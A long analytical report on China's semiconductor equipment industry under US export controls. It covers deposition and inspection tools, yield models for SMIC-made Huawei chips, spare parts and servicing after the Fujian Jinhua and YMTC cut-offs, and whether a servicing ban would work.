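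Piotech, based in Shenyang, focuses on CVD, especially plasma-enhanced CVD. It gained about four percentage points of the world CVD market between 2019 and 2024, nearly all in the last two years. Its revenue nearly doubled to 4.2 billion yuan (about $590 million) in the first nine months of 2025, but its net income fell 27% in the first half, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. Chinese toolmakers were cutting prices to win business from foreign suppliers. Piotech also sells ALD tools. Liu (2026) reports in *Top China chip toolmakers consolidate to build national champions, defy US curbs* that Piotech is seeking to buy Wuxi Shangji, which would bring it into PVD.

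There is less public evidence about which nodes the tools are used for. Lin and colleagues say that, until 2025, Chinese tools in general gained share mainly in advanced logic and NAND flash, where fabs felt the most urgency. Some Chinese deposition tools must therefore be running in advanced fabs, though perhaps only on the easier layers. Because suppliers publish few test results, the ratings below are rough judgements based on sales, customers and the difficulty of each film.

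| Films | Chinese suppliers | At 28 nm and above | Around 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metals by PVD | Naura | Established | Probably good enough for most layers, less so for the thinnest barriers |
| Oxides grown in furnaces | Naura | Established | Probably good enough |
| Insulators and hard masks by plasma-enhanced CVD | Piotech, Naura | Established | Probably good enough, with more downtime |
| Crystal films by epitaxy | AMEC | Early sales | Weak |
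| Films by ALD | Piotech, AMEC | Early sales | Weak for permanent films in transistors and memory cells |

### The hardest films to replace

A deposition tool is much easier to replace if the fab later removes the film it deposits than if the film stays in the chip and affects its electrical behaviour. A carbon hard mask, for example, only has to survive an etch step and come off cleanly. If a Chinese tool makes the mask slightly uneven, engineers can often adjust the etch recipe to compensate.

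The insulator in a DRAM capacitor is probably the hardest film for Chinese suppliers to replace, and China can't make good HBM without it. The film is only a few nanometres thick and has to line a very deep structure evenly. The charge a capacitor holds at a given voltage is proportional to its area divided by the insulator's thickness, so a cell whose film is 10% too thick holds 9% less charge. If the film is too thin, charge leaks away. With billions of cells on a chip, even a few weak spots per million would be too many. ENVALITH lists memory capacitors among the processes where chipmakers have already approved Tokyo Electron's tools for production, which makes switching suppliers slow even outside China.

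Gate insulators made by ALD rank close behind. A small change in thickness shifts the voltage at which the transistor switches on. China faces this problem even before it reaches gate-all-around transistors, because 7 nm transistors also use hafnium oxide as a gate insulator. 周 and 李 (2026), analysts at the Chinese broker Soochow Securities, expect gate-all-around transistors and taller memory stacks to place still greater demands on ALD.

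Epitaxy is difficult because the tool has to preserve a perfect crystal while controlling how much germanium goes into it, and the fab can't repair a misplaced row of atoms afterwards. Chinese fabs need epitaxy for the source and drain of 7 nm transistors, and would need it even more for gate-all-around transistors.

Without EUV machines, Chinese fabs rely more on multi-patterning, which makes China's weakness in ALD worse because fabs usually use ALD to deposit the spacers. But spacers are temporary and stand on fairly shallow structures, so depositing them is probably the first advanced ALD job that a Chinese tool could take over.

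The figure of under 1% for ALD may already be out of date. According to Lin and colleagues, most Chinese vendors record revenue about a year after receiving an order, so sales in 2024 mostly reflect what fabs ordered in 2023. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) reports record orders, including for deposition tools, though component shortages could delay deliveries. Nobody outside the industry can tell how many of these orders are for ALD.

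## Metrology and inspection tools: finding faults and raising yield

An etch or deposition tool can drift out of adjustment and keep processing wafers. The fab can find the problem soon afterwards by checking those wafers, or weeks later when the finished chips fail electrical tests. Metrology and inspection tools make the early check possible, and one American company, KLA, makes most of them.

### How the tools measure and inspect

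Fabs measure line width in two ways. A scanning electron microscope sweeps a narrow beam across a line and counts the electrons the surface gives off. Edges give off more, so each line appears as two bright peaks, and the distance between them is the width. The other method shines light on a patch of identical lines and records how much returns at each wavelength. Software then searches for the width, height and wall slope that would produce the same spectrum. This method is faster, but it gives only an average over the patch, and the answer is wrong if the software's model of the structure is wrong.

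To measure film thickness, the tool bounces polarised light off the wafer. Some of the light reflects from the top of the film and some from the bottom, and how the two reflections combine depends on the thickness. Measuring metals that block light requires X-rays or another method.

Overlay is the sideways error between one layer and the layer beneath it. To measure it, the fab prints small gratings in both layers, in the gaps between chips. If the gratings line up, light comes back equally bright on the left and the right. For small errors, the difference in brightness is proportional to the offset, but the constant of proportionality depends on the films in between. The fab therefore prints two pairs of gratings, one shifted on purpose by a distance d and the other by −d. If the brightness differences are A₁ for the first pair and A₂ for the second, the constant cancels:

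overlay error = d × (A₁ + A₂) / (A₁ − A₂)

With d = 20 nm, A₁ = 0.22 and A₂ = −0.18, the error is 2 nm. The fab uses the result to correct the lithography machine before the next batch.

An inspection tool finds particles on a bare wafer by spinning the wafer under a laser. A clean surface reflects the light away at one angle, while a particle scatters some of it towards a detector. For particles much smaller than the wavelength, the scattered light is proportional to the sixth power of the particle's diameter divided by the fourth power of the wavelength. A particle half as wide therefore scatters 1/64 as much light, and halving the wavelength increases the scattered light by only a factor of 16.

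A patterned wafer scatters light across its whole surface, so the inspection tool photographs each chip and subtracts the image of its neighbour. Any remaining difference is a possible defect. Many are harmless, such as a slight change in brightness where a film is thinner, and the software has to discard these without discarding real faults.

A defect on a photomask does more damage than one on a wafer, because lithography copies it onto every wafer printed with that mask. Mask inspection compares the mask with its design file or with an identical area on the same mask. EUV masks are mirrors with many thin layers, and ordinary ultraviolet light can miss faults buried inside them. Lasertec, a Japanese company, sells tools that inspect these masks with EUV light. Chinese fabs have no EUV machines, so they do not yet need these tools.

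### Optical tools and electron beams

Light with a wavelength of 200 nm blurs anything smaller than about 100 nm. An optical tool can still detect a 20 nm defect as a faint smudge in the subtracted image, but it can't show the defect's shape. An electron beam can resolve about 1 nm. It also finds some faults that light misses, such as a contact hole that stops short of the metal below. The unconnected contact charges up under the beam and looks brighter or darker than its neighbours.

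The drawback of electron beams is that they are slow. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres. An optical tool that divided it into squares 50 nm wide and read 10 billion of them a second would finish in 47 minutes. An electron beam reading squares 5 nm wide would have 100 times as many to cover, and at 100 million a second it would take almost 11 months. A machine with 100 such beams would still need more than three days. Fabs therefore search wafers with optical tools and use electron beams to examine suspicious spots, or to check small areas while developing a process.

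### The yield model

Suppose fatal defects fall on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre. A chip of area A then receives A × D defects on average, and the probability that it receives none is its yield:

Y = exp(−A × D)

For a large AI processor of 8 square centimetres, a defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre gives a yield of about 45%. At 0.2, the yield is 20%.

The same defects affect smaller chips much less. The table includes a Huawei phone chip, which Ahmad and Wagner (2026) measured in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* It also includes two generations of Huawei's Ascend AI processors, with areas from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Each of these Ascend processors combines two dies (separate pieces of silicon), and the table gives the area of one.

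| Chip | Area | Yield at 0.1 | Yield at 0.2 | Yield at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 phone chip | 1.4 cm² | 87% | 76% | 50% |
| Ascend 950 die | 4.0 cm² | 67% | 45% | 14% |
| Ascend 910C die | 6.65 cm² | 51% | 26% | 4% |
| Large AI processor | 8.0 cm² | 45% | 20% | 2% |

Even 0.1 is hard to achieve, because defects from every step add up. If 1,000 steps contribute equally, each step can leave only one fatal defect per 14 wafers.

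The model underestimates yield when defects cluster, as they usually do, because five defects in one chip still ruin only one chip. A common correction is Y = (1 + A × D/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α = 2, the estimated yield of the large AI processor at a defect density of 0.2 is 31% instead of 20%. AI processors also have many identical cores, so designers can include spares and switch off the faulty ones.

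In other cases the model overestimates yield. If a film is too thin near the edge of the wafer, all the chips there may fail, even if there are few particles. Some chips compute correctly but can't be sold because they run too slowly or use too much power. D also varies between designs, since smaller particles can ruin a finer pattern.

### From poor yield to good

A new process usually starts with a poor yield, and engineers improve it by finding a cause of failure, fixing it and checking the result. A wafer goes through more than 700 steps over three months, according to *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (Castellano, 2026). If engineers relied only on the final electrical test, they would wait up to three months to see whether a fix had worked. When a chip failed, they would also have to work out which of the hundreds of steps was responsible. Inspection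 right after a step can reveal the problem in hours or days.

If each round of finding and fixing faults removes a fifth of the remaining defects, getting from 0.5 defects per square centimetre to 0.1 takes a little over seven rounds. That is nearly two years at three months a round, or about seven months if inspection cuts each round to one month. Real progress is less regular, but the example shows how much slow feedback can delay it.

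Inspection also limits the damage when a mature process goes wrong, because a faulty chamber spoils every wafer that passes through it until someone notices. Castellano estimates that losing one 25-wafer cassette costs about $544,000 at TSMC's 3 nm node and $338,500 at 5 nm.

A factory without good inspection tools can still make chips, but fewer of them will work. Its other machines keep running, and the electrical test separates the good chips from the bad. About 65 processors of 8 square centimetres fit on a wafer, so a yield of 45% gives 29 good chips and a yield of 20% gives 13. If processing the wafer costs $10,000, each good chip costs about $345 at the higher yield and $770 at the lower.

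The government can subsidise the extra cost, but the lost capacity is harder to replace. The factory with the lower yield has to process 2.2 times as many wafers for the same output, and each wafer takes up time on lithography machines that Chinese fabs cannot freely buy. Withholding inspection tools therefore makes the lithography controls more effective. Overlay measurement is the closest to indispensable, because multi-patterning at 7 nm tolerates errors of only a few nanometres and a fab can't correct an error it hasn't measured.

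### KLA's share and its rivals

Castellano puts KLA's share of the metrology and inspection market at 73.8% in 2025, up from 72.6% in 2024. Applied Materials is second at 9.8%, down from 11.1%. The market grew from $6.0 billion in 2020 to $12.9 billion in 2025.

KLA's own figure is lower. Its slides for the March 2026 quarter gave a share of 58%, according to AllMind AI's *KLA Q3 FY2026 slides*, and the Henry Fund (2026), a student investment fund at the University of Iowa, uses about 60%. The gap probably comes mostly from which other products each source counts as process control, the trade's name for metrology and inspection together, because the estimates of KLA's own sales nearly agree. Castellano's figures imply that KLA sold about $9.5 billion of these tools in 2025. Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026) says process control made up 7.4% of spending on wafer equipment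 that year, which is $8.9 billion at KLA's market estimate of about $120 billion. That is less than Castellano's figure for KLA alone, so the 7.4% is more likely to be KLA's own part of equipment spending. With $8.9 billion of sales and a 58% share, the whole market would be about $15 billion.

KLA had revenue of $12.2 billion in the year to June 2025. Process control brought in 90% of it, but that includes servicing as well as new machines.

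Recent shares for each type of tool are hard to find. The best public breakdown, by Khan and colleagues, uses data from 2019, when China's share was tiny in every type.

| Task | World market, 2019 | Leading firms | China's share, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding defects on wafers | $3.0 billion | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech, ASML | 1.3% |
| Measuring line width | $1.6 billion | KLA, Hitachi High-Tech, ASML, Onto, Applied Materials | 3.4% |
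| Inspecting and repairing masks | $0.94 billion | KLA, Lasertec, Zeiss, Applied Materials | 0% |
| Measuring films and bare wafers | $0.54 billion | KLA, Bruker, Rigaku, Screen | under 1% |
| Inspecting wafer-level packaging | $0.2 billion | Camtek, Onto | 0% |

KLA's rivals each have a narrower speciality. Applied Materials is best known for electron-beam tools that examine defects after an optical tool has found them, and Japan's Hitachi High-Tech for electron microscopes that measure line width. The American company Onto and the Israeli company Nova sell optical tools for measuring line width and films, while Lasertec specialises in masks.

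The United States could by itself cut off most of the world's supply of these tools, but it would need Japan's help to stop sales of Hitachi's microscopes. Israel is not usually part of the supplier coalition, but tools from the Israeli company Nova could replace some of KLA's and Onto's.

Withholding these tools from China would also cost KLA less now than usual, because another customer would probably buy them. In its *Q4 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), KLA estimates its order backlog at about $12.5 billion. That is around nine months of revenue at the rate of the September 2026 quarter, when sales reached $4.14 billion, according to I-Connect007. Customers wait about a year for a typical machine and up to two years for some.

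### Why newcomers struggle

A new maker of inspection tools needs a very bright, stable light source at a short wavelength, because small particles scatter little light. It also needs lenses and mirrors that work at that wavelength with almost no distortion. Few companies can make these parts. KLA says new capacity for optical components takes 12 to 24 months to build, and it is already negotiating with suppliers about its needs for 2029 and later.

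Software is the next obstacle, because a more sensitive tool picks up more harmless differences as well as more real defects, and an engineer can't use a list of a million suspicious spots. To train and test the software, a supplier needs images of real defects from many processes and evidence of which defects made chips fail. KLA gets this experience from nearly every leading chipmaker, while a Chinese supplier works mostly with Chinese fabs, which are a few nodes behind. Better AI should make the algorithms easier to write, but it can't supply images from processes a company has never seen.

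Rick Wallace, KLA's chief executive, gave another reason on the July 2026 earnings call. He described process control as a "very high mix, low volume market", so a newcomer has to develop many different machines and sells few of each. KLA also has 1,600 to 1,700 applications engineers who help customers decide what to measure. Wallace has an interest in telling investors that his company is hard to copy, but the slow progress of Chinese suppliers supports his claim.

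### Chinese suppliers by product and node

According to Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026), Chinese suppliers had about 12% of their home market for metrology and inspection in 2025, and China's total spending on chipmaking equipment was $46.7 billion. If metrology and inspection made up about 11% of that spending, as in Castellano's and KLA's world figures, Chinese suppliers sold roughly $600 million of these tools at home. By comparison, KLA spent $399 million on research and development in a single quarter.

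On the same earnings call, Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, said Chinese memory makers spend most of their process control budget with local suppliers. That is hard to reconcile with the 12% figure, unless he meant only the companies that US rules already bar from buying KLA's tools. Wallace neither confirmed nor disputed Arya's claim.

There is little public evidence about how well individual Chinese tools perform. In the table, only RSIC's node comes from an outside assessment, by Khan and colleagues, which describes the situation in 2019. The other nodes are rough judgements based on the kinds of tool each firm sells and on Yole Group's finding that China still imports most of its high-end tools.

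| Firm | Main products | Where the tools probably work in production |
|---|---|---|
| Skyverse | Defect inspection on bare and patterned wafers; film thickness; overlay | 28 nm and above |
| Jingce | Film thickness; optical line width; electron-beam review of defects | 28 nm and above, with some measurements at finer nodes |
| RSIC | Film thickness; optical line width | Some measurements at 14 nm |
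| Dongfang Jingyuan | Electron-beam inspection and line width | 28 nm and above |

These firms are likely to replace foreign tools first in measuring film thickness and optical line width. A fab can check the accuracy of a new tool for these measurements fairly quickly by cutting up a few wafers and looking at them under an electron microscope. Tools that find defects on patterned wafers are harder to verify, because a fab that has only the new tool doesn't know which defects it has missed.

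Mask inspection may be the weakest point. Khan and colleagues found no Chinese supplier in 2019. A missed fault on a mask can ruin the same spot in every chip printed with it. A fab without an inspection tool can print a test wafer and inspect that instead, but this check is slower and uses time on the lithography machine.

### Yields at SMIC

SMIC does not publish yields for Huawei's AI chips, so the available figures come from press reports with unnamed sources. *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* (Shilov) relayed a figure of about 20% for the Ascend 910B in 2024, along with doubts about it. *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* (Tsai and Li) cites a Financial Times report that the 910C's yield had reached nearly 40% by February 2025. Huawei was aiming for 60%, which Tsai and Li describe as the industry standard.

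The yield model can turn these figures into defect densities. The 910B has one die and the 910C has two of the same type, so the calculation uses a die area of 6.65 square centimetres for both.

| Chip | Yield | Implied defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B, 2024 | 20% | 0.24 |
| Ascend 910C, February 2025 | 40% | 0.14 |
| Huawei's target | 60% | 0.08 |

If 60% is normal for such a large die, any foundry would lose about 40 dies out of every 100, and SMIC lost about 20 more. A lack of inspection tools can explain only some of those 20. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) attributes SMIC's poor yields to an immature process, export controls and the size of the dies, but does not say how much each contributes. The export controls affect yields in several ways. They force SMIC to use more multi-patterning steps, each of which can add defects, and they have led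 foreign toolmakers to withdraw service engineers.

If better inspection had removed half of the extra defects, the defect density would have fallen from 0.14 to about 0.11, and the yield would have risen from 40% to 49%. Half is probably too high, because SMIC presumably still has the foreign inspection tools it bought before the controls. A reasonable guess is that SMIC loses between a few and ten dies in every hundred because of missing inspection tools.

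Results from Cambricon, another Chinese customer of SMIC, suggest that other causes matter a lot. Only about 20% of the AI dies SMIC made for Cambricon met its requirements, according to Tom's Hardware. At the defect density implied for the 910C, even a die of 8.5 square centimetres, about the largest that a lithography machine can print, should have a yield of 31%. Die size therefore can't explain the whole gap between Cambricon's yield and the 910C's, and neither can SMIC's inspection tools if it uses the same ones for both customers. Cambricon's design or its speed and voltage targets may account for the rest, although the two reports may use different definitions of yield.

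Evidence on the yield of SMIC's newest process, N+3, is even weaker. A Korean analyst expected around 30% at 5 nm, according to SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, while Wccftech reported a rumour of 60–70% but doubted it. Ahmad and Wagner took apart a phone chip made on N+3 and found that it matched the density of TSMC's older 6 nm process, but that the process was more complex and harder to control. Its transistor fins were taller and narrower than TSMC's, so SMIC can evidently control features a few nanometres wide. But a chip in a finished phone has already passed its tests, so examining it doesn't reveal how many others failed.

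Huawei has reduced its exposure to poor yields by making its dies smaller. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks improving yield is the likely reason for the change. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, the smaller size would raise the yield of each die from 40% to about 57%, but it leaves each processor with less silicon to compute with.

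China also plans to make more wafers. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) gives a target of 100,000 wafers, presumably per month, up from fewer than 20,000. Patel and colleagues had estimated SMIC's capacity alone at 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, so the starting point is uncertain.

Yield at SMIC probably isn't limiting Huawei's output this year. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which requires 2.1 million good dies. About 143 of these dies fit on a wafer, so even at a yield of 30%, SMIC would need only around 4,200 wafers a month. Epoch AI identifies HBM as the tighter limit. Other Chinese designers may be more affected by the shortage of good dies, since 15 AI chip firms are competing for SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers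 chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026).

Inspection may matter more for HBM than for the processors. HBM is made by stacking eight or more memory dies, and one bad die or connection can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 98% chance of being good, a stack of eight has an 85% chance and a stack of twelve has a 78% chance. At 95% per layer, those figures fall to 66% and 54%. KLA says HBM makers now spend nearly as heavily on some types of inspection as makers of advanced logic chips. CXMT, which Huawei increasingly depends on for memory, is expanding its HBM production and now needs more of these tools.

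## Spare parts, subsystems and servicing

How long a fab's existing tools keep working under an embargo depends on spare parts and skilled engineers, and the original maker supplies much of both.

### What a tool needs after delivery

In an etch tool, the plasma that cuts the wafer also slowly wears away the chamber walls and the ring around the wafer, so engineers have to replace these parts regularly. In a deposition tool, the film also builds up inside the chamber and eventually flakes off onto wafers. Pumps clog with powder, seals harden, and lamps and lasers dim.

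After fitting a new part, which is often the easy step, the engineer has to restore the tool's earlier performance. This involves checking gas flows, temperatures and power against a reference, processing test wafers and adjusting the settings until the chamber matches neighbouring chambers. Some of this requires the maker's diagnostic software. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) lists proprietary software and process settings, along with precision parts, as things independent repair firms may struggle to replace.

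Toolmakers also station engineers at their customers' fabs. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron have full-time staff there who calibrate tools, swap parts and do preventive maintenance. Other engineers help the customer tune its process, which is useful because they have often seen the same fault at another fab.

Parts and servicing are a large business. Tokyo Electron earned 626 billion yen (about $4 billion) from parts, maintenance and modifications in the year to March 2026, according to TrendForce. At ASML, servicing and upgrades made up about 30% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

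### How fast a fleet would shrink

If 3% of a fab's working tools fail each month and the fab can't get parts to repair them, the share still running after t months is 0.97^t, or 69% after one year and 48% after two. The 3% is an assumption, since toolmakers and fabs don't publish failure rates, but it can be used to compare a fab's options.

| Situation | Tools lost each month | Running after one year | Running after two years |
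|---|---|---|---|
| No parts and no repairs | 3% | 69% | 48% |
| Local engineers fix half of the failures | 1.5% | 83% | 70% |
| The fab strips one failed tool to repair two others | 1% | 89% | 79% |
| Local repair and stripping together | 0.5% | 94% | 89% |
| Stockpile lasts one year, then no parts | 0%, then 3% | 100% | 69% |

A stockpile only delays the decline. A year's stock for a fleet of 100 tools has to cover 36 repairs, and the fab has to guess which parts they will need. It can easily store several years' worth of ceramic rings, but spare lasers are expensive and rubber seals deteriorate on the shelf.

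A fab can fix one broken tool with parts from another only if the two failed for different reasons. If one has a broken pump and the other a broken power supply, the fab can make one working tool from the two, but not if both need the same part. Stripping tools for parts therefore helps with random breakdowns but does little for parts that wear out on every tool at about the same age.

The number of working tools is also an imperfect guide to output. A wafer has to pass through every type of tool, so the scarcest type limits the output of the whole line. Worn tools usually drift before they stop, so yield may fall while every machine is still running. But a company with both old and new lines can move parts and tools to the lines it cares about most. If only a fifth of a company's etch tools worked on AI chips, it could lose half its etch tools and still keep those lines fully equipped, provided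 the older tools were similar enough.

### Fujian Jinhua in 2018

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company in Jinjiang, had built a $6 billion plant to make DRAM and was developing the manufacturing process with UMC, a Taiwanese foundry. By October 2018 it had about 1,000 employees and a pilot line that produced 5,000 usable wafers a month. It was months away from full production of 60,000 a month.

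At the end of that month, the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying Jinhua, and the Justice Department charged it with stealing trade secrets from the American memory maker Micron. (A US judge acquitted it in 2024.) The foreign engineers left so quickly that many of their Chinese colleagues found out only afterwards, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018). Applied Materials' staff packed up on the day of the ban, and KLA and Lam Research recalled theirs. ASML, although it is Dutch, pulled out within days and abandoned its work on a second production line. UMC suspended the joint research on 31 October.

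Naura kept shipping equipment, and Jinhua looked for more in Japan and South Korea, but this did not save the project. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that production would stop by March 2019, when imported materials ran out. By then more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent were back in Taiwan. Jinhua offered foreign chipmakers the use of its new plant in return for technology and expertise. KrASIA's *Its rise cut short, Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua* relays a report that Jinhua even considered Micron as a buyer.

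Signs of a revival appeared about four years later, in November 2022, when Huawei engineers were reportedly arriving to help restart the plant and refit it for logic chips, according to Lu's *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*. Jinhua never became the large DRAM maker that Beijing had planned, but the cut-off left China's toolmakers with a test site they badly needed. The plant is now a key site where Chinese suppliers test new tools and materials on a working production line, according to KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*.

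### YMTC in 2022

One of the controls the United States issued in October 2022 barred "US persons" from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, wherever they work. For NAND flash, "advanced" meant 128 layers or more, and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main NAND maker, was already producing 128-layer memory.

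KLA's legal department told staff in China to stop sales and service to such fabs by 11:59 p.m. on 11 October, according to Roh and Bae (2022), in *KLA to stop chip tool supply to customers in China*. That same week, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam began or prepared to pull employees out of YMTC. The Asia Business Daily's *US Plans Tailored Controls on China* reported that support for installed tools had stopped and installation of new ones was on hold. KLA, Lam and others withdrew dozens of technicians and paused upgrades, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*.

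The rule also led several American citizens and green-card holders to leave YMTC itself, including some who had reportedly been key to its technical breakthroughs, according to Benzinga. Toolmakers withdrew their American staff from SMIC and CXMT as well, but a later understanding with Washington let Dutch and Japanese companies keep people on site until their contracts ended, according to *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* in American Affairs.

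The withdrawal hurt YMTC but did not shut it down. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* cited a source who said at the time that the company could probably keep some lines running on stockpiled components. YMTC then laid off about 10% of its workforce, according to btarunr's *Sanctions-hit YMTC Laying Off 10 Percent of its Workforce*. After the United States also put YMTC on the Entity List, the company's expansion slowed because it could no longer import key equipment, TechPowerUp reported. Yet by early 2025 it was shipping memory with 292 layers, according to TechInsights findings reported by TechPowerUp, and it was turning to Chinese tools for new capacity. In May 2026 it was preparing a stock-market listing, according to Global Times' *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026).

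American companies do not seem to have resumed support for YMTC's advanced lines, which have probably gone about four years without it. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), a former White House official's testimony to Congress, says that the rule made American companies halt all on-site and remote maintenance at advanced Chinese fabs. In 2026, ChinaTalk still described such servicing as prohibited.

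Jinhua and YMTC lost many of the same suppliers, so their outcomes must have differed mostly because of what each had left. Jinhua had no finished process of its own, and it lost UMC's and ASML's engineers and its imported materials before reaching volume production. YMTC had a product on sale, employees who ran the tools every day, a stock of components and suppliers outside the United States. It could also learn from Jinhua's experience, and Chinese toolmakers had improved in the meantime.

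McGuire cites the near-collapse of Jinhua as evidence that controls on chipmaking equipment have a significant effect. That inference is fair for a new fab, which needs the toolmakers' engineers to get its process working. YMTC is a better comparison for a fab like SMIC's, which already makes advanced chips in volume.

### Inside the tools

Toolmakers buy many of the main units in their machines, known as subsystems, from specialists. The same few specialists supply Lam, Tokyo Electron and often their Chinese competitors. The ratings of Chinese alternatives below are rough judgements based on what their makers sell and how demanding each part is, because neither the makers nor their customers publish much test data.

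| Subsystem | Leading foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers | How good the Chinese alternatives probably are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-frequency generators | Advanced Energy, MKS (United States); Daihen (Japan); Comet (Switzerland) | Hengyunchang | Adequate for many deposition steps, weaker for the hardest etching |
| Vacuum pumps | Edwards (Britain, Swedish-owned); Ebara (Japan); Pfeiffer (Germany) | Hanbell, KYKY | Adequate for clean processes, weaker with corrosive gases |
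| Vacuum valves | VAT (Switzerland) | Kinglai | Adequate for simple valves, weak for fast pressure control |
| Electrostatic chucks | Shinko, NGK, Toto (Japan) | U-Precision | Early |
| Gas controllers | Horiba, Fujikin (Japan); MKS, Brooks (United States) | Sevenstar, part of Naura | Adequate at mature nodes |
| Ceramic parts | Kyocera, NGK (Japan); CoorsTek (United States) | Kematek | Adequate for many parts |

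The radio-frequency generator feeds power to the plasma through a matching network, which adjusts constantly as the plasma changes. Most systems are designed for an electrical load of 50 ohms. If the load rises to 75 ohms, the share of power reflected back is ((75 − 50)/(75 + 50))², or 4%. At 3 kilowatts, 120 watts never reach the plasma, enough to change the etch rate noticeably. The hardest etch steps also switch the power on and off thousands of times a second at several frequencies, and the network has to keep up. This is probably where Chinese generators are furthest behind.

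Pumps and valves control the pressure in the chamber. One kind of pump has blades that spin tens of thousands of times a minute and knock gas molecules out of the chamber. A valve between the chamber and the pump opens or closes slightly to hold the pressure steady, and other valves let wafers in and out. A valve may have to move millions of times without leaking or shedding particles, which is hard to prove without years of use in fabs. VAT has that record of use and sells most of the vacuum valves in the chip industry.

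The electrostatic chuck is a ceramic plate that holds the wafer with an electric charge, because a clamp would cover part of the wafer's surface. A little helium behind the wafer carries heat into the chuck, which has separate heating zones. If the ceramic wears unevenly, one patch of the wafer runs warmer and etches at a different rate. Gas controllers measure the flow of each gas and correct it within a fraction of a second. Ceramic linings protect the chamber from the plasma.

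There seems to be no public breakdown by country of the parts in Naura's or AMEC's tools. In November 2025 McGuire expected China's toolmakers to remain extremely reliant on American and allied components for years. The United States began restricting American inputs for Chinese toolmakers in 2022 and has since put most of these companies on the Entity List. AMEC and Naura kept growing anyway, partly because, as McGuire told Congress, the allies restrict component exports to Chinese toolmakers only when the parts are specially designed for controlled tools. At the same hearing, Ball argued in *Export Control Loopholes* (2025) that uncontrolled components allow Chinese companies to rebuild advanced equipment for themselves.

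Naura and AMEC have therefore probably reduced their dependence on American subsystems much more than their dependence on Japanese and European ones. A Chinese toolmaker that can't buy a generator from Advanced Energy can try Daihen or Comet before it has to rely on a new Chinese supplier. But a different generator produces a slightly different plasma, so the toolmaker may have to adjust its recipes and repeat customers' trials. Parts already limit how much Chinese toolmakers can deliver, since the reports of record orders in 2026 also warned of component shortages.

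Withholding subsystems would slow the repair of foreign tools in Chinese fabs and limit the production of Chinese replacements. In a letter quoted by Business Standard, members of Congress from both parties asked the administration to press allies for controls on all the equipment and subcomponents that China can't make itself. But subsystem suppliers are spread over more countries than toolmakers. An effective embargo would need the cooperation of Switzerland, Britain and Germany as well as the usual supplier coalition, and would have to cover parts that are also used in solar-panel factories and laboratory equipment.

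### Would a ban on servicing work?

The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would push allied toolmakers to stop servicing tools at the most important Chinese fabs. Most of the debate about it concerns ASML's DUV lithography machines, but it would also affect Tokyo Electron's etch, deposition and coating tools. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the bill might not pass before 2027.

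Supporters expect a ban to disable Chinese fabs fairly soon. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all the tools would be inoperable within a year. FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, says more cautiously that Huawei's lithography fleet could become obsolete within a few years. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) points out that DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months and could run indefinitely with continued servicing.

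For random breakdowns to stop 90% of a fleet within a year, as the one-year forecast requires, about 17.5% of the working tools would have to fail permanently each month, nearly six times the rate assumed earlier. The decline could be that steep if no one but the maker could do the six-monthly maintenance, because every machine would be due for it within six months. But the American Enterprise Institute says only that ASML often does this work, which leaves open how much of it others could learn.

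Critics think local engineers could do much of the servicing. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and the industry often uses subcontractors, who would also be Chinese. If the companies left, these workers would remain, and the fabs could offer them more money. ASML does fly in specialists for some jobs. ChinaTalk considers parts the bigger problem, but says that unauthorised copies are common throughout the industry and that a Beijing company, RSLaser, might supply light sources for ASML's machines. The makers of some original parts might also be allowed to keep selling them, because the bill is vague about toolmakers' component suppliers.

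American tools in Chinese fabs provide some evidence, since American companies stopped servicing them at advanced sites in 2022. McGuire describes SMIC's most advanced fab as completely cut off from American technology, yet says it has expanded capacity and improved yields. He credits allied tools and maintenance, which must have helped. But Tokyo Electron's engineers are unlikely to have repaired Lam's etch chambers, and no allied company makes a full replacement for KLA's inspection tools. SMIC must therefore have kept enough of its American machines working or found other tools for the same work.

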